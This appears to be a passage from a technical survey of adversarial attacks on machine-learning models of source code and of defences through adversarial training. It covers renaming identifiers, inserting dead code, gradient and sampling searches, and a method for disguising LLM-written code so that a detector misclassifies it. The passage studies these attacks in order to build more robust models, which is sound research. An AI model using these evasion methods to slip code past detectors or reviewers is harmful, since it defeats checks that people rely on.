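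Researchers also differ on what counts as the same behaviour. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, require the changed program to compile and to produce the same output for every legal input. An added print statement breaks this rule if "output" includes printed text, but not if it means only returned values. Ramakrishnan and colleagues allow added print statements.

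### What "small" means for code

People don't notice when each pixel value in an image changes by a few units. Yefet and colleagues point out that every change to code is visible, so they limit the attacker to a single change per program. Ramakrishnan and colleagues limit the number of transformations. *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) limits the number of places in the program that change.

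These limits are a poor measure of how different the program looks. When Yefet and colleagues renamed `array` to `ttypes` in the sorting function, that one change replaced nine tokens. Declaring the unused variable `upperhexdigits` was also one change, but it left the existing tokens unchanged.

### Whether unnatural names should count

Renaming a variable to any unused name keeps a program working, even if no programmer would choose that name. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, argue that names like these shouldn't count as valid changes. In one of their examples, an attack renames the variable `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, which a human reviewer would probably reject. They cite a finding that 21.7% of patches to the Eclipse and Mozilla projects were rejected for bad names or for breaking coding conventions.

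The ALERT attack uses a language model to suggest variable names that fit the surrounding code, and keeps the 30 closest in meaning to the original. In one example, it replaces `buffer` with `queue`. Four programmers rated 100 altered functions for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. ALERT's names averaged close to 4, while names picked at random by an earlier attack averaged about 2.

Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, dispute that ALERT's names are natural. They had GPT-4 rate more than 50,000 adversarial examples from four attacks that replace identifiers. ALERT's examples averaged 1.94 out of 5, and those from the best of the four attacks averaged 2.33. They conclude that more than 80% of ALERT's examples are detectable.

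The two studies used different programs and instructions, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-4 also saw the original code next to the altered code and was told which was which. Its scores therefore measure how much worse the new names are than the old ones, which is easier to judge than whether code seen on its own has been attacked. Six human annotators broadly agreed with GPT-4, but on ALERT's examples their scores matched exactly only 49% of the time.

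Mu and colleagues also trained a smaller model to score code without seeing the original. When they treated scores of 2 or less as signs of an attack, the model wrongly flagged between 4% and 9% of unaltered programs, depending on the dataset. A service that receives mostly unaltered code would get a lot of false alarms at that rate.

The choice of names greatly affects how robust a model appears. Mu and colleagues attacked CodeBERT, a language model pre-trained on code, after training it to detect vulnerabilities. ALERT succeeded on 1.67% of programs, while the attack with random names succeeded on 41.94%.

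The relevant figure depends on who will read the code. Someone submitting a patch to an open-source project has to get it past reviewers, but a malware author doesn't. Natural names are useful for testing because a drop in performance can't be blamed on strange-looking code. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for models that repair programs, uses them for this reason and renames only one identifier per program.

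Allowing variables to be renamed to anything during training is safer but can reduce accuracy. If no renaming can change a model's answer, the model isn't using names, which often carry information. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, renaming a variable from `sushu` (Chinese for "prime number") to `maxindex` changed the model's prediction of what the program does. A model that ignored names would withstand this attack but couldn't use the original name as a clue.

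### The k-adversary

Ramakrishnan and colleagues define an attacker who may apply several transformations in a row. A transformation t takes a program x and a parameter r, such as a new variable name, and returns a changed program t(r, x). A sequence q consists of k transformations and their parameters, and applying it to x gives

$$q(x) = t_k(r_k, \ldots\, t_2(r_2,\, t_1(r_1, x)))$$

The *k-adversary* is an ideal attacker that always finds the sequence with the highest loss in Q<sup>k</sup>, the set of all sequences of length k. Finding that sequence is the inner search in the training objective for programs, and real attacks can only approximate it.

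### Why the search is hard in the worst case

Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that the k-adversary's problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input size, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

The proof starts from a problem about finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between a fixed number of states, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. The problem is to decide, given m automata, whether there is a string that all of them accept. This is known to be PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

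Suppose there are two automata and the only symbol is `a`. One automaton has the states 0 and 1, switches between them at every symbol and accepts in state 1. The other cycles through the states 0, 1 and 2 and accepts in state 0. The proof turns them into a program that stores their starting states:

```
v1 = 0
v2 = 0
```

Apart from one that changes nothing, the only transformation takes a symbol as its parameter and replaces both values with the states the automata would move to on reading that symbol. The loss is 1 if both values are accepting states and 0 otherwise. Applying the transformation three times with the symbol `a` changes the values to 1 and 1, then 0 and 2, then 1 and 0. The final values are both accepting states, so both automata accept the string `aaa` and the attacker has reached a loss of 1.

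In general, a sequence of transformations represents a string, and the highest possible loss is 1 exactly when all the automata accept some common string. If there are m automata with at most n states each, there are at most n<sup>m</sup> combinations of states. A string that returns to an earlier combination can be shortened, so k = n<sup>m</sup> transformations are always enough. A fast algorithm for the k-adversary would therefore solve the automata problem quickly.

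The proof has little bearing on ordinary programs. Its transformation changes the values the program assigns, so it doesn't preserve behaviour, and its loss is designed for the proof rather than taken from a trained network. The result concerns attackers in general, and renaming variables to fool a real model could be easier.

The proof also needs k to grow exponentially with the number of automata, whereas experiments use values such as 1 or 5. For a fixed k, the number of sequences grows only polynomially with the number of transformations and names, but it can still be far too large to search. If there are eight transformations and each takes one new name from a vocabulary of 15,000 tokens, five steps allow up to (8 × 15,000)<sup>5</sup>, or about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, sequences.

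### Filling in a program sketch

The algorithm by Ramakrishnan and colleagues tries out the transformations one sequence at a time but uses gradients to choose the names. Suppose a model has to predict a function's name from these two lines, where `price` and `tax` are parameters:

```
total = price + tax
return total / price
```

The attacker may rename a local variable, rename a parameter or insert a print statement, and k is 2. The search then works as follows:

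1. **List the sequences.** Three transformations in two steps give 3² = 9 sequences.
2. **Leave holes.** Renaming the local variable and then the parameter `price` gives the program sketch `●1 = ●2 + tax`, followed by `return ●1 / ●2`.
3. **Compute the gradient.** With placeholders in the holes, one backward pass scores every token. Each hole appears twice, so the search averages its two scores.
4. **Choose the names.** After one gradient step on the one-hot input, each hole gets the token with the highest value, but different holes must get different tokens.
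5. **Compare.** The search runs the network on the finished program and measures the loss. It repeats steps 2 to 5 for the other sequences and keeps the program with the highest loss.

Suppose `count` has an average gradient of 0.9 at the first hole and 0.7 at the second, while `index` has 0.6 and 0.5. `count` scores higher at both holes, but using it for both would make the function compute `count = count + tax` and return `count / count`, which is always 1. The search could instead use `count` for the first hole and `index` for the second. Neither name may be `tax`, which is already in use. Yefet and colleagues check for such clashes with existing names in their attack.

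Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared names chosen this way with random ones. They attacked a recurrent network that predicts the names of Java functions and whose F1 score was 37.8 on unaltered code. The table shows how many points the score fell when the attacker could use only one kind of transformation.

| Transformation | Random name | Gradient-chosen name |
|---|---|---|
| Wrap the code in error handling | 2.5 | 9.4 |
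| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| Insert a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Unroll a loop once | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Using the gradient to choose names, rather than choosing them at random, made the biggest relative difference to renaming, which did almost no harm with random names. Unrolling a loop leaves no hole to fill with a name, so there was no name to choose.

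Their full set of eight transformations also includes renaming fields and replacing `true` or `false` with an equivalent comparison. For k = 5, this gives 8<sup>5</sup> = 32,768 sequences per program, so they tried only ten, chosen at random. The attack and its evaluation took just over three hours for 20,000 test programs and code2seq, a network that reads paths through the syntax tree. At that speed, trying all the sequences would take about 430 days.

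They also tested how much the sampling missed by raising the number of sequences from ten to 50. This lowered the F1 score of a recurrent network from 29.7 to 27.4, and each additional ten sequences made less difference than the last. They concluded that ten were enough. However, 50 is only 0.15% of all sequences, so the samples could easily have missed a rare one that does much more damage.

### Following the gradient for one variable

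Yefet and colleagues' search is narrower. It picks one variable, computes the gradient for that variable's one-hot vector and tries the names with the highest scores. If none of them fools the model, it computes a new gradient from each of the new programs and continues. The amount of searching depends on the width, which is the number of names it tries from each gradient, and the depth, which is the number of rounds.

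For code2vec, both settings were 2, so the search tried at most two names in the first round and four in the second, using three gradients in total. It took a few seconds at most. Across the models tested, the search changed up to 94% of predictions to a wrong answer. To attack with dead code, it adds an unused variable and looks for a harmful name for it in the same way.

The search can't find two changes that work only together, and it doesn't try changes without a gradient, such as swapping two statements.

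### Choosing the place as well as the name

Ramakrishnan and colleagues choose the variable to rename at random, even though some variables may matter much more to the model than others. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) found that attacks on a model that summarises code succeeded 88.81% of the time when they targeted identifiers in method statements, compared with 27.12% for identifiers in `throw` statements.

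Srikant and colleagues search for the places and the names together. Write P for the original program as a list of one-hot vectors, one for each token. The variable z<sub>i</sub> is 1 if position i changes and 0 if it doesn't, and u<sub>i</sub> is the one-hot vector of the new token. The altered program is

$$P' = (1-z)\cdot P + z\cdot u$$

The search may change at most k places in a program, counting all occurrences of a variable as one place. It also counts each point where a print statement or dead code could be inserted as a place, so the same formula covers these insertions.

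The search lets z and u take values between 0 and 1 so they have useful gradients. In the two-line function, it might select `total` with a weight of 0.7 and `price` with 0.3, and replace `total` with a mixture of 60% `count` and 40% `index`. After each gradient step, a projection keeps the weights within their limits. At the end, the search samples a real program, using the weights as probabilities.

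Srikant and colleagues tried updating z and u together (joint optimisation) and in turns (alternating optimisation). Alternating optimisation requires two gradients per round instead of one, but it needed only three rounds, compared with ten for joint optimisation.

They also found that the loss changes very unevenly between nearby points, which makes a single gradient unreliable. They therefore smoothed the loss by averaging it over ten points, each made by adding a little random noise to u.

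The next table shows the results for a recurrent network that predicts the names of Python functions. The researchers used only functions whose names the network had predicted perfectly. The success rate is the share of words in those names that the network got wrong under attack.

| Search | One place | Five places |
|---|---|---|
| Random places, random names | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Random places, gradient-chosen names | 19.87% | 37.50% |
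| Joint optimisation | 23.32% | 41.95% |
| Alternating optimisation | 23.16% | 43.53% |
| Joint optimisation with smoothing | 23.95% | 48.70% |
| Alternating optimisation with smoothing | 30.25% | 51.68% |

When the search could change only one place in the program, choosing that place well raised the success rate by about three percentage points, and smoothing the alternating version raised it by another seven. Smoothing takes more computation, because three rounds with two gradients each and ten points per gradient require about 60 passes through the network. But extra steps did not help the search that chose places at random, so more computation alone doesn't explain the difference.

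Random changes had no effect here, although they lowered the F1 score in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments. A likely reason is that this test excluded functions on which the network already made mistakes, and the network may have been more certain about the rest.

### Sampling names without gradients

Zhang and colleagues' search needs only the probabilities that the model returns, so it also works when an attacker can't compute gradients. It is based on Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard method for exploring a large set by random steps. In each step, it picks a random identifier defined in the program and a random new name that the program doesn't already use. If p(x) is the probability the model gives to the correct class for the current program x, the search accepts the renamed program x′ with probability

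$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{1-p(x')}{1-p(x)}\right\}$$

Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90. If a new name lowers this to 0.80, the ratio is 0.20/0.10 = 2, so the search always accepts it. If the name raises the probability to 0.95, the ratio is 0.5, and the search accepts it half the time. Sometimes accepting a name that raises the probability helps the search move past programs where no single renaming would lower it.

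Zhang and colleagues attacked two networks that identify which of 104 programming problems a C or C++ program solves, using 1,000 programs for each network. The search fooled a recurrent network on 71.3% of the programs and a network that reads syntax trees on 92.1%, and all the altered programs still worked. A genetic algorithm designed for ordinary text fooled the recurrent network 92.5% of the time, but only 11.1% of those programs were valid. The genetic algorithm also took several days, while the search took several hours.

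Most queries that try random names are wasted. To measure how much a more directed search helps, Yang and colleagues compared ALERT with the sampling method, giving both the same list of natural names. ALERT changes variables one by one, starting with those that matter most to the prediction, and uses a genetic algorithm if that fails. Across three tasks with CodeBERT, ALERT's average success rate was 39.06%, compared with 24.99% for the sampling method. On average over the models tested, ALERT needed about half as many queries.

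Even so, using ALERT in training takes a lot of computation. Mu and colleagues report that it makes more than 2,000 queries per example when attacking a CodeBERT model that detects duplicated code. At that rate, one pass over the model's 90,102 training examples would need about 180 million queries.

| Search | What it needs from the model | What it skips |
|---|---|---|
| Program sketches | One gradient and one loss per sketch | Most sequences when k is large, and most places |
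| Gradient-guided renaming | Gradients, and one output per name tried | Changes that work only in combination |
| Joint or alternating optimisation | Gradients for mixtures of places and names | Changes to control flow |
| Metropolis-Hastings sampling | One output per name tried | Everything except renaming, and any hint about which name to try |

### Rewriting control flow with a language model

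Changes to control flow have no gradient, and writing a behaviour-preserving rule for each takes work. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a large language model to suggest changes instead. Their search splits the program into blocks and prompts the language model for versions of each block with added dead code, different control flow or reordered statements. It discards any that don't parse, ranks the rest by similarity to the original block and tries combinations of them on the model under attack. If none succeeds, it renames identifiers in the best version so far.

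This gives the attacker many more options than a fixed list of rules, but less certainty that the program still works. Duan and colleagues don't claim that the versions are formally equivalent, and they ran the altered programs only for part of the vulnerability-detection data. Many of the hand-written rules that Hort and colleagues checked changed the code's behaviour, so some of the language model's versions probably do too. For example, a loop altered to run one time too many still parses and looks very similar to the original.

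## Training code models against a weaker adversary

Most attacks on code models are too slow to repeat for every program in every epoch. In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues made adversarial training practical for small networks by training against a weaker attacker than the one they used for testing. Later work on pre-trained code models mostly saves computation in other ways, such as running the attack only once or adding noise to the embeddings.

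### One transformation at a time

Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the attacker apply one transformation per program during training (k = 1) and five during testing (k = 5). With eight transformations to choose from, each program has eight sketches at k = 1, compared with 32,768 at k = 5. For 100,000 programs, that means 800,000 sketches instead of about 3.3 billion, which is few enough to generate in full before training starts.

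Generating the sketches in advance also removes the need to run a parser or rewriting tool during training, because the search only has to choose names.

In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) measured how long it takes to modify programs for adversarial training. Renaming variables in a training set of 1,000 programs took 0.1 seconds, because they could do it directly in the arrays of numbers that their network reads. Structural changes took 7 seconds, because they had to turn the arrays back into programs, rewrite the programs and convert them again. Trying 20 structural changes per program would therefore add more than two minutes to every epoch, compared with two seconds for 20 renamings.

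Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested two architectures, seq2seq and code2seq, on predicting function names in four datasets of Java and Python functions. Seq2seq is a recurrent network that reads tokens. The table shows its F1 scores on csn/java, the Java functions in the public CodeSearchNet collection. The attacker uses gradients to choose names.

| Training | Unaltered code | Attacked with k = 5 |
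|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3 | 9.8 |
| Adversarial, k = 1 | 37.8 | 29.7 |

The attack lowered the ordinary network's score by 70% and the adversarially trained network's by 21%. Under attack, the adversarially trained network scored 29.7, almost as high as the ordinary network's score on unaltered code. The 29.7 is an upper bound, since the attack tried only ten sequences per program. The adversarially trained network also scored 5.5 points higher than the ordinary one on unaltered code, perhaps because the altered programs served as extra training data.

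Training against an adversary that applies one transformation (k = 1) doesn't guarantee robustness to one that applies five (k = 5), because the weaker adversary can produce only some of the programs that the stronger one can. It can still help if the effects of the transformations roughly add up. Suppose the correct name scores 1 point higher than the next-best name, and each transformation can reduce this lead by 0.3. Four transformations are then enough to change the prediction. If training lowers each reduction to 0.1, five transformations reduce the lead by only 0.5, and the prediction stays correct. But if two transformations are harmless separately and harmful together, training with k = 1 never includes the harmful combination.

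Two methods fill the holes with less computation than following the gradient. Plain augmentation applies a random transformation with a random name and trains on the result, so it needs no extra passes through the network. A random search fills every sketch with random names and keeps the version with the highest loss, which takes up to eight forward passes per program. Choosing the names by gradient adds a backward pass for each sketch.

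Choosing names by gradient is probably worth the extra backward passes, because names chosen this way did far more damage than random ones in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attacks. Training on random names would rarely expose a network to the most damaging ones.

The same training improved code2seq much less, possibly because code2seq reads only a sample of the paths through the syntax tree. A harmful name may be missing from the sample used to compute the gradient and then appear in the next one, which makes the gradient a less reliable guide for choosing names. An inserted statement also creates many new paths at once, whereas it adds only a few tokens to seq2seq's input.

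### A much smaller gain in type prediction

Bielik and Vechev trained networks to predict the types of expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript, such as whether a variable holds a number or a string. Programs contained about 140 expressions on average, and a change anywhere in a program could affect the prediction for any of its expressions.

The adversary could make any change that left the correct type the same, even if the program then behaved differently. For example, it could replace the number 2 with 7, because both are numbers. It could also rename variables, add function parameters and insert dead code.

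The next table shows accuracy on unaltered programs and then robustness, both in per cent. A prediction counts as robust only if it is correct on the original program and on every altered version tried.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent) | 88.2 / 44.9 | 87.5 / 51.9 |
| DeepTyper (recurrent, with links between uses of a variable) | 88.4 / 52.4 | 87.1 / 55.1 |
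| GCN (graph) | 82.6 / 49.1 | 81.9 / 49.3 |
| GNT (graph, with attention) | 89.3 / 47.4 | 88.3 / 50.0 |
| GGNN (graph, with gates) | 86.7 / 52.1 | 86.1 / 57.9 |

Adversarial training raised robustness by 0.2 to 7 points and lowered accuracy by about one point. Bielik and Vechev attribute the small gains to the networks processing the whole program even when only a small part of it determines the answer. They therefore combined adversarial training with two other methods.

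One of these lets the network abstain. It gets an extra output for "no answer", and the loss on an example becomes

$$-\log\left(o\,p_{\text{correct}} + p_{\text{abstain}}\right)$$

Here p<sub>correct</sub> and p<sub>abstain</sub> are the probabilities of the correct type and of abstaining. With o = 1, moving probability from the correct type to abstaining leaves the loss unchanged, while moving it to a wrong type raises the loss. When the network is uncertain, it therefore does best by abstaining. If o stayed at 1, the network could reach zero loss by always abstaining, so training starts with a larger o, which rewards correct answers, and lowers it gradually.

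The other method removes edges from the program's graph. A graph network passes information along these edges between the nodes of the syntax tree. Bielik and Vechev use gradients to find the nodes that matter for each prediction, then use a solver to search for a small set of edge types that still connects them to the node being predicted. In their example, the result of `parseInt(hex, radix)` is a number whatever the arguments are called. Once the network no longer receives the argument names, renaming `hex` to `color` can't change this prediction. Removing edges also makes the inner search easier, because it can skip any part of the program that no longer has a path to the prediction.

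The method trains several networks in sequence. The first predicts a type only when its confidence is very high, and writes the predicted types into the program. Each later network uses the types already written to predict some of the remaining ones. With seven GNT networks, the system made predictions in about 30% of cases, with 99.93% accuracy. Of the predictions that were correct on unaltered code, 90% stayed correct under every alteration tried, and the system abstained on the other 10%.

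A final network then answers the remaining questions, so the system no longer abstains. The GGNN version reached 87.7% accuracy and 67.0% robustness, with robustness about 15 points higher than after ordinary training. Adversarial training alone had added only 5.8 of those points. The networks have to train one after another, so training ten takes about ten times as long as training one.

### Whether the two results conflict

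The studies have no model, task or measure in common, and several differences could explain the gap.

Bielik and Vechev use a much stricter test than Ramakrishnan and colleagues. They try up to 1,300 sets of changes per prediction, and a single error means the prediction is not counted as robust. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measure the F1 score on the worst of ten altered programs, which gives a predicted name partial credit if some of its words are correct.

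The training searches also differ. Bielik and Vechev tried 20 random sets of changes per example in each epoch. If each set independently had a 0.1% chance of fooling the network, the training search would find an error for about 2% of examples per epoch, while the test would find one for about 73%. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead used gradients in both training and testing, with at most eight sketches per program to try in training and ten sequences in the test.

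The perturbation sets also differ. Bielik and Vechev's attacker can change many places at once in a file of up to 3,000 tokens, while the other study's attacker makes at most five changes to a single function.

The results are therefore compatible. Training on single transformations can greatly reduce the damage from a limited attack on short functions, while training on a few random changes to whole files can still leave many predictions vulnerable to a long search. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the task itself, because nobody has run both tests on the same model.

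Srikant and colleagues report that training with their attack, which optimises the places to change as well as the new names, produces more robust models. This supports the idea that the quality of the training search matters.

### Does the theory still hold for programs?

Mądry and colleagues justified adversarial training with a theorem about the gradient at the worst alteration of an input. They applied it to images, whose pixels can change by small amounts. But the training step changes only the model's weights, which are continuous even when the inputs are programs, and the theorem allows a finite set of altered inputs.

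Suppose a program has two allowed versions, with losses of 1 and 3. A small enough weight update that lowers the higher loss also lowers the worst-case loss, because the other loss stays well below it. If the search finds only the version with a loss of 1, the update may leave the higher loss unchanged or even raise it. Discrete inputs make the worst version harder to find, but the update is still valid once the search finds it.

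Gao, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code*, developed a theoretical foundation for adversarial training against attacks that rewrite programs, and derived a simple training method from it. They tested the method against existing attacks and a stronger one they developed. They report that it improved the robustness of every model they evaluated, and by more than the other defences did.

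### Adding noise to the names

*Mutual Learning-Based Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Code Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) moved from networks trained from scratch to CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, which are pre-trained on large amounts of code but are small compared with current language models. Its method, MARVEL, adds noise to the embeddings of identifiers instead of searching for new names. Identifiers that receive more of the network's attention get more noise, and MARVEL then uses gradients to make the noise more harmful.

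MARVEL trains two copies of the model, one on the noisy embeddings and the other on clean code. Each copy's loss gives 70% of the weight to the correct label and 30% to agreement with the other copy. A final classifier combines their outputs.

Wang and colleagues attacked the finished models on five tasks with ALERT, Metropolis-Hastings sampling and CODA, which changes a program's structure before renaming its identifiers. The table shows attack success rates (%) against CodeBERT before and after MARVEL.

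| Task | ALERT | Metropolis-Hastings | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the author | 38 → 9 | 69 → 12 | 85 → 13 |
| Detect vulnerabilities | 59 → 30 | 71 → 70 | 98 → 80 |
| Predict the kind of failure | 73 → 38 | 48 → 45 | 68 → 54 |
| Identify the problem solved (Java) | 34 → 11 | 39 → 18 | 59 → 11 |
| Identify the problem solved (Python) | 54 → 14 | 50 → 35 | 38 → 12 |

The attack success rate, averaged over all tasks and attacks, fell from 59% to 30% for CodeBERT, with similar drops for the other two models. Accuracy on unaltered code changed by at most about three points. But the gains were very uneven. Vulnerability detection remained almost as easy to attack with Metropolis-Hastings sampling as before, and CODA still fooled the model on four out of five programs. The large gains in identifying authors come from a test set of only 132 files.

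Attack success rates are hard to compare between studies. Mu and colleagues found that ALERT fooled a CodeBERT vulnerability detector on only 1.67% of programs, compared with 59% here.

MARVEL also adds random noise when the trained model is used, so the same program can get slightly different scores each time. The attacks choose which change to keep by comparing scores, and the noise may make those comparisons unreliable. Some of the improvement could therefore come from noisy comparisons rather than a more robust model. Averaging the scores from several queries for each candidate would show how much.

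Training a single model on noisy embeddings was less reliable than training the pair. On the author task, it lowered ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT from 38% to 20%, but raised it against UniXcoder from 46% to 65%. It also reduced GraphCodeBERT's accuracy from 77.3% to 68.9%. When both copies received clean code, the models were about as easy to attack as before or easier, so the gains depended on the noise.

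SPACE, an earlier adversarial training method that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, didn't reduce the average success rate of attacks. The rate was 60% for CodeBERT and 63% for UniXcoder with SPACE, compared with 59% and 56% after ordinary training.

Models take about four times as long to train and to run with MARVEL as with ordinary fine-tuning, and need about twice the memory. For CodeBERT on the author task, training took 3.5 times as long without gradient updates to the noise, 5.7 times with the standard setting and 8 times with the largest number of updates tested. Updating the noise with gradients made the models harder to attack than using noise alone, but many updates could lower accuracy.

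### Attacking a tenth of the training set once

In *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2025) used offline augmentation to train a detector that classifies code as written by a person or a language model. They give two examples of small edits that cause an existing detector, CodeGPTSensor, to fail. It classified a Java function as written by a language model with 99.99% confidence. After the researchers changed a `for` loop to an equivalent `while` loop, it classified the function as written by a person with 99.90% confidence. Renaming the variable `j` to `n` in another function had the same effect.

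The improved detector, CodeGPTSensor+, trains on examples from a genetic search called MIST. The search keeps a population of 30 versions of a program and improves them as follows:

1. Combine pairs of versions by exchanging some of their new variable names.
2. Change each resulting version again, with equal chances of renaming an identifier or changing the structure. CodeT5, a language model for code, suggests the names.
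3. Score each version by the detector's confidence in the correct answer, the difference in meaning between the old and new names, and the number of characters changed.
4. Keep the 30 versions with the best trade-offs between these scores.

The search chooses structural changes that make the code look more like the other class. For example, if people write 20% of a certain kind of loop as `while` loops, MIST converts each such `for` loop with 20% probability when disguising code written by a language model.

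To save computation, Yin and colleagues attack a random 10% of the training programs, and only once. If the search finds a version of a program that fools the detector, they use the first one it finds. Otherwise they use the version that most lowers the detector's confidence. They then fine-tune the detector for one epoch on a mix of 70% original and 30% altered programs.

The next table shows each attack's success rate against the original detector and the average number of queries needed for the first success. MOAA is another genetic search, but it only renames identifiers.

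| Attack | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 20.6%, 184 queries | 6.2%, 167 queries |
| CODA | 29.4%, 348 queries | 6.8%, 342 queries |
| MOAA | 49.6%, 195 queries | 53.6%, 42 queries |
| MIST | 53.8%, 59 queries | 60.2%, 49 queries |

These averages leave out failed attacks, which can take many more queries. MIST can run for up to five rounds per identifier, so it can run 30 rounds on a function with six identifiers. Each round produces 30 new versions, so MIST may have to score 930 versions, including the starting population. If 54% of attacks succeed after 59 queries and the rest use the full 930, the average is about 460 queries per function. Attacking only a tenth of the training set therefore saves a lot of computation.

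After adversarial training, the detector's accuracy on unaltered code rose from 96.7% to 97.0% for Java and stayed at 99.2% for Python. On test programs altered by MIST, accuracy rose from 32.5% to 94.4% for Java and from 26.0% to 96.9% for Python. The detector recognised 97.4% of the altered Java functions written by a language model, up from 6.5%.

Both detectors were tested on the same altered programs, however, so the test doesn't measure the new detector's accuracy against an attacker who searches again for its remaining weaknesses. The 94.4% and 96.9% are therefore upper bounds on robust accuracy and could be far too high. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, did run new attacks on their finished models.

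Yin and colleagues also trained separate detectors on examples from each of the four attacks and tested each detector on examples from all four. This test too used only old examples, all of which had fooled the original detector. The retrained detectors usually did best against the attack they were trained on. Those trained on ALERT or CODA did worse on examples from MOAA and MIST. Training on MIST examples gave high accuracy against all four attacks, including 96.1% on MOAA's Python examples.

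### Noise that improves ordinary accuracy

*Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses noise in a similar way to MARVEL. Its method, EDAT-MTL, adds noise to identifier embeddings and takes several gradient steps to make the noise more harmful to the model. A shared network learns to predict both a vulnerability's type and the lines that contain it. As in projected gradient descent, the amount of computation grows with the number of gradient steps.

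With the noise, CodeT5's F1 score for predicting vulnerability types rose from 62.5% to 74.8%. CodeBERT also became better at finding vulnerable lines. The 20% of lines it rated most suspicious contained 65% of the vulnerable ones, up from 56%. The average number of harmless lines a developer would have to read before reaching a vulnerable one fell from 6.2 to 2.8.

These figures measure performance on ordinary code, and the evaluation includes no attack such as ALERT or CODA. The gains therefore show that noise can help a network learn from scarce examples, but not that it makes the network harder to fool. Inferring robustness from accuracy is also risky because, in MARVEL's results, SPACE raised CodeBERT's accuracy on four of the five tasks without making it more robust on average.

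### Large code models

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a survey from November 2025, describes adversarial training through data augmentation as the main emerging defence against rewritten code, but warns that such training can reduce performance on ordinary code and may not protect against new kinds of attack.

Some recent methods transform programs by fixed rules instead of searching for the version with the highest loss. Contrastive learning, for example, trains a model to give similar internal representations to different versions of the same program and different representations to unrelated programs. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) applies this to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, using transformations such as renaming variables, reversing branches and replacing loops with equivalent ones.

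A model that performs well on such changes may still be vulnerable to attack. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that UniXcoder's performance fell by only 0.1% on average after behaviour-preserving transformations, and suggests that contrastive pre-training is the reason. But when Wang and colleagues attacked a UniXcoder vulnerability detector with no additional defence, the three attacks succeeded on 64%, 80% and 92% of programs. The two studies fine-tuned their models separately, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the attacks could try many versions of each program and keep the most harmful, which isn't possible with a fixed set of transformations.

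*SemRep* (2026) extends training on behaviour-preserving transformations to a model that generates code. It tests robustness on code-editing tasks with rewritten documentation, syntax and formatting. Code editing is closer to how developers use current models than predicting a function's name is, but the changes again come from fixed rules rather than a search for the model's weak points.

Spiess and colleagues found that even random renaming can lower large models' accuracy, so these models could benefit from better training. None of the studies described here repeatedly attacked a large generative code model during training and then attacked the finished model again, so they don't show how much robustness this would add, how much it would reduce ordinary performance, or whether training on single transformations would still protect against five. The search would also take more computation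 than for a classifier, because checking a candidate can require generating a whole program and running its tests.

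## How much search training needs: evidence from text classifiers

Replacing a word in a film review with a synonym requires no parser or compiler, and the new text doesn't have to run. Researchers can so attack text classifiers much more often than code models, even at every training step. This makes it easier to measure how much robustness more search adds.

### Searching one sentence

Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "A charming film with a clever ending" a 90% probability of being positive. The attacker may replace "charming" with "delightful" or "pleasant", "film" with "movie" or "picture", and "clever" with "smart" or "ingenious". Each of these words has three options, counting the original, so there are 3³ − 1 = 26 altered versions. Suppose only one of them, "A charming picture with a smart ending", brings the probability below 50%. The effort a search takes is measured in queries,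 and each query is one text scored by the classifier.

Random sampling has a 1 in 26 chance of picking the right version. Testing 13 different versions would find it half the time.

Greedy search tests all six single replacements and keeps the one with the lowest probability. Suppose that is "pleasant", at 60%, with "smart" second at 65%. The search then tests the four replacements for the other two words, keeps the best, and tests the two replacements for the last word. The search takes 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 queries and fails because it never goes back to "charming".

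Greedy search by word importance first deletes each word in turn to measure the change in probability, which takes three queries. It then goes through the words in order of importance, testing two replacements for each and keeping the better one. The search fails after nine queries if "charming" comes first, but succeeds after seven if the order is "clever", "film", "charming".

Best-first search keeps a list of all the versions tested so far and always continues from the most promising one. It starts with the same ten queries as greedy search. If the four versions that combine "pleasant" with another replacement all score above 65%, it returns to the version with "smart". It then has three new versions to test, one of which is the adversarial example, so the search takes at most 13 queries in total.

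The differences grow with the length of the text. For W words with T replacements each, greedy search takes up to T × W(W + 1)/2 queries, and ranking by deletion takes up to W + WT. With 100 words and four replacements each, that is up to 20,200 queries for greedy search, compared with up to 500 for ranking by deletion.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues compared such searches in *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), using the same synonyms and limits for each. The table shows the results for BERT, a pre-trained language model, on Yelp reviews. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

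| Search | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 61 |
| Words ranked by gradient | 33.2% | 55 |
| Words ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 189 |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 |
| Beam search (keeps the eight best versions at each step) | 42.7% | 5,546 |
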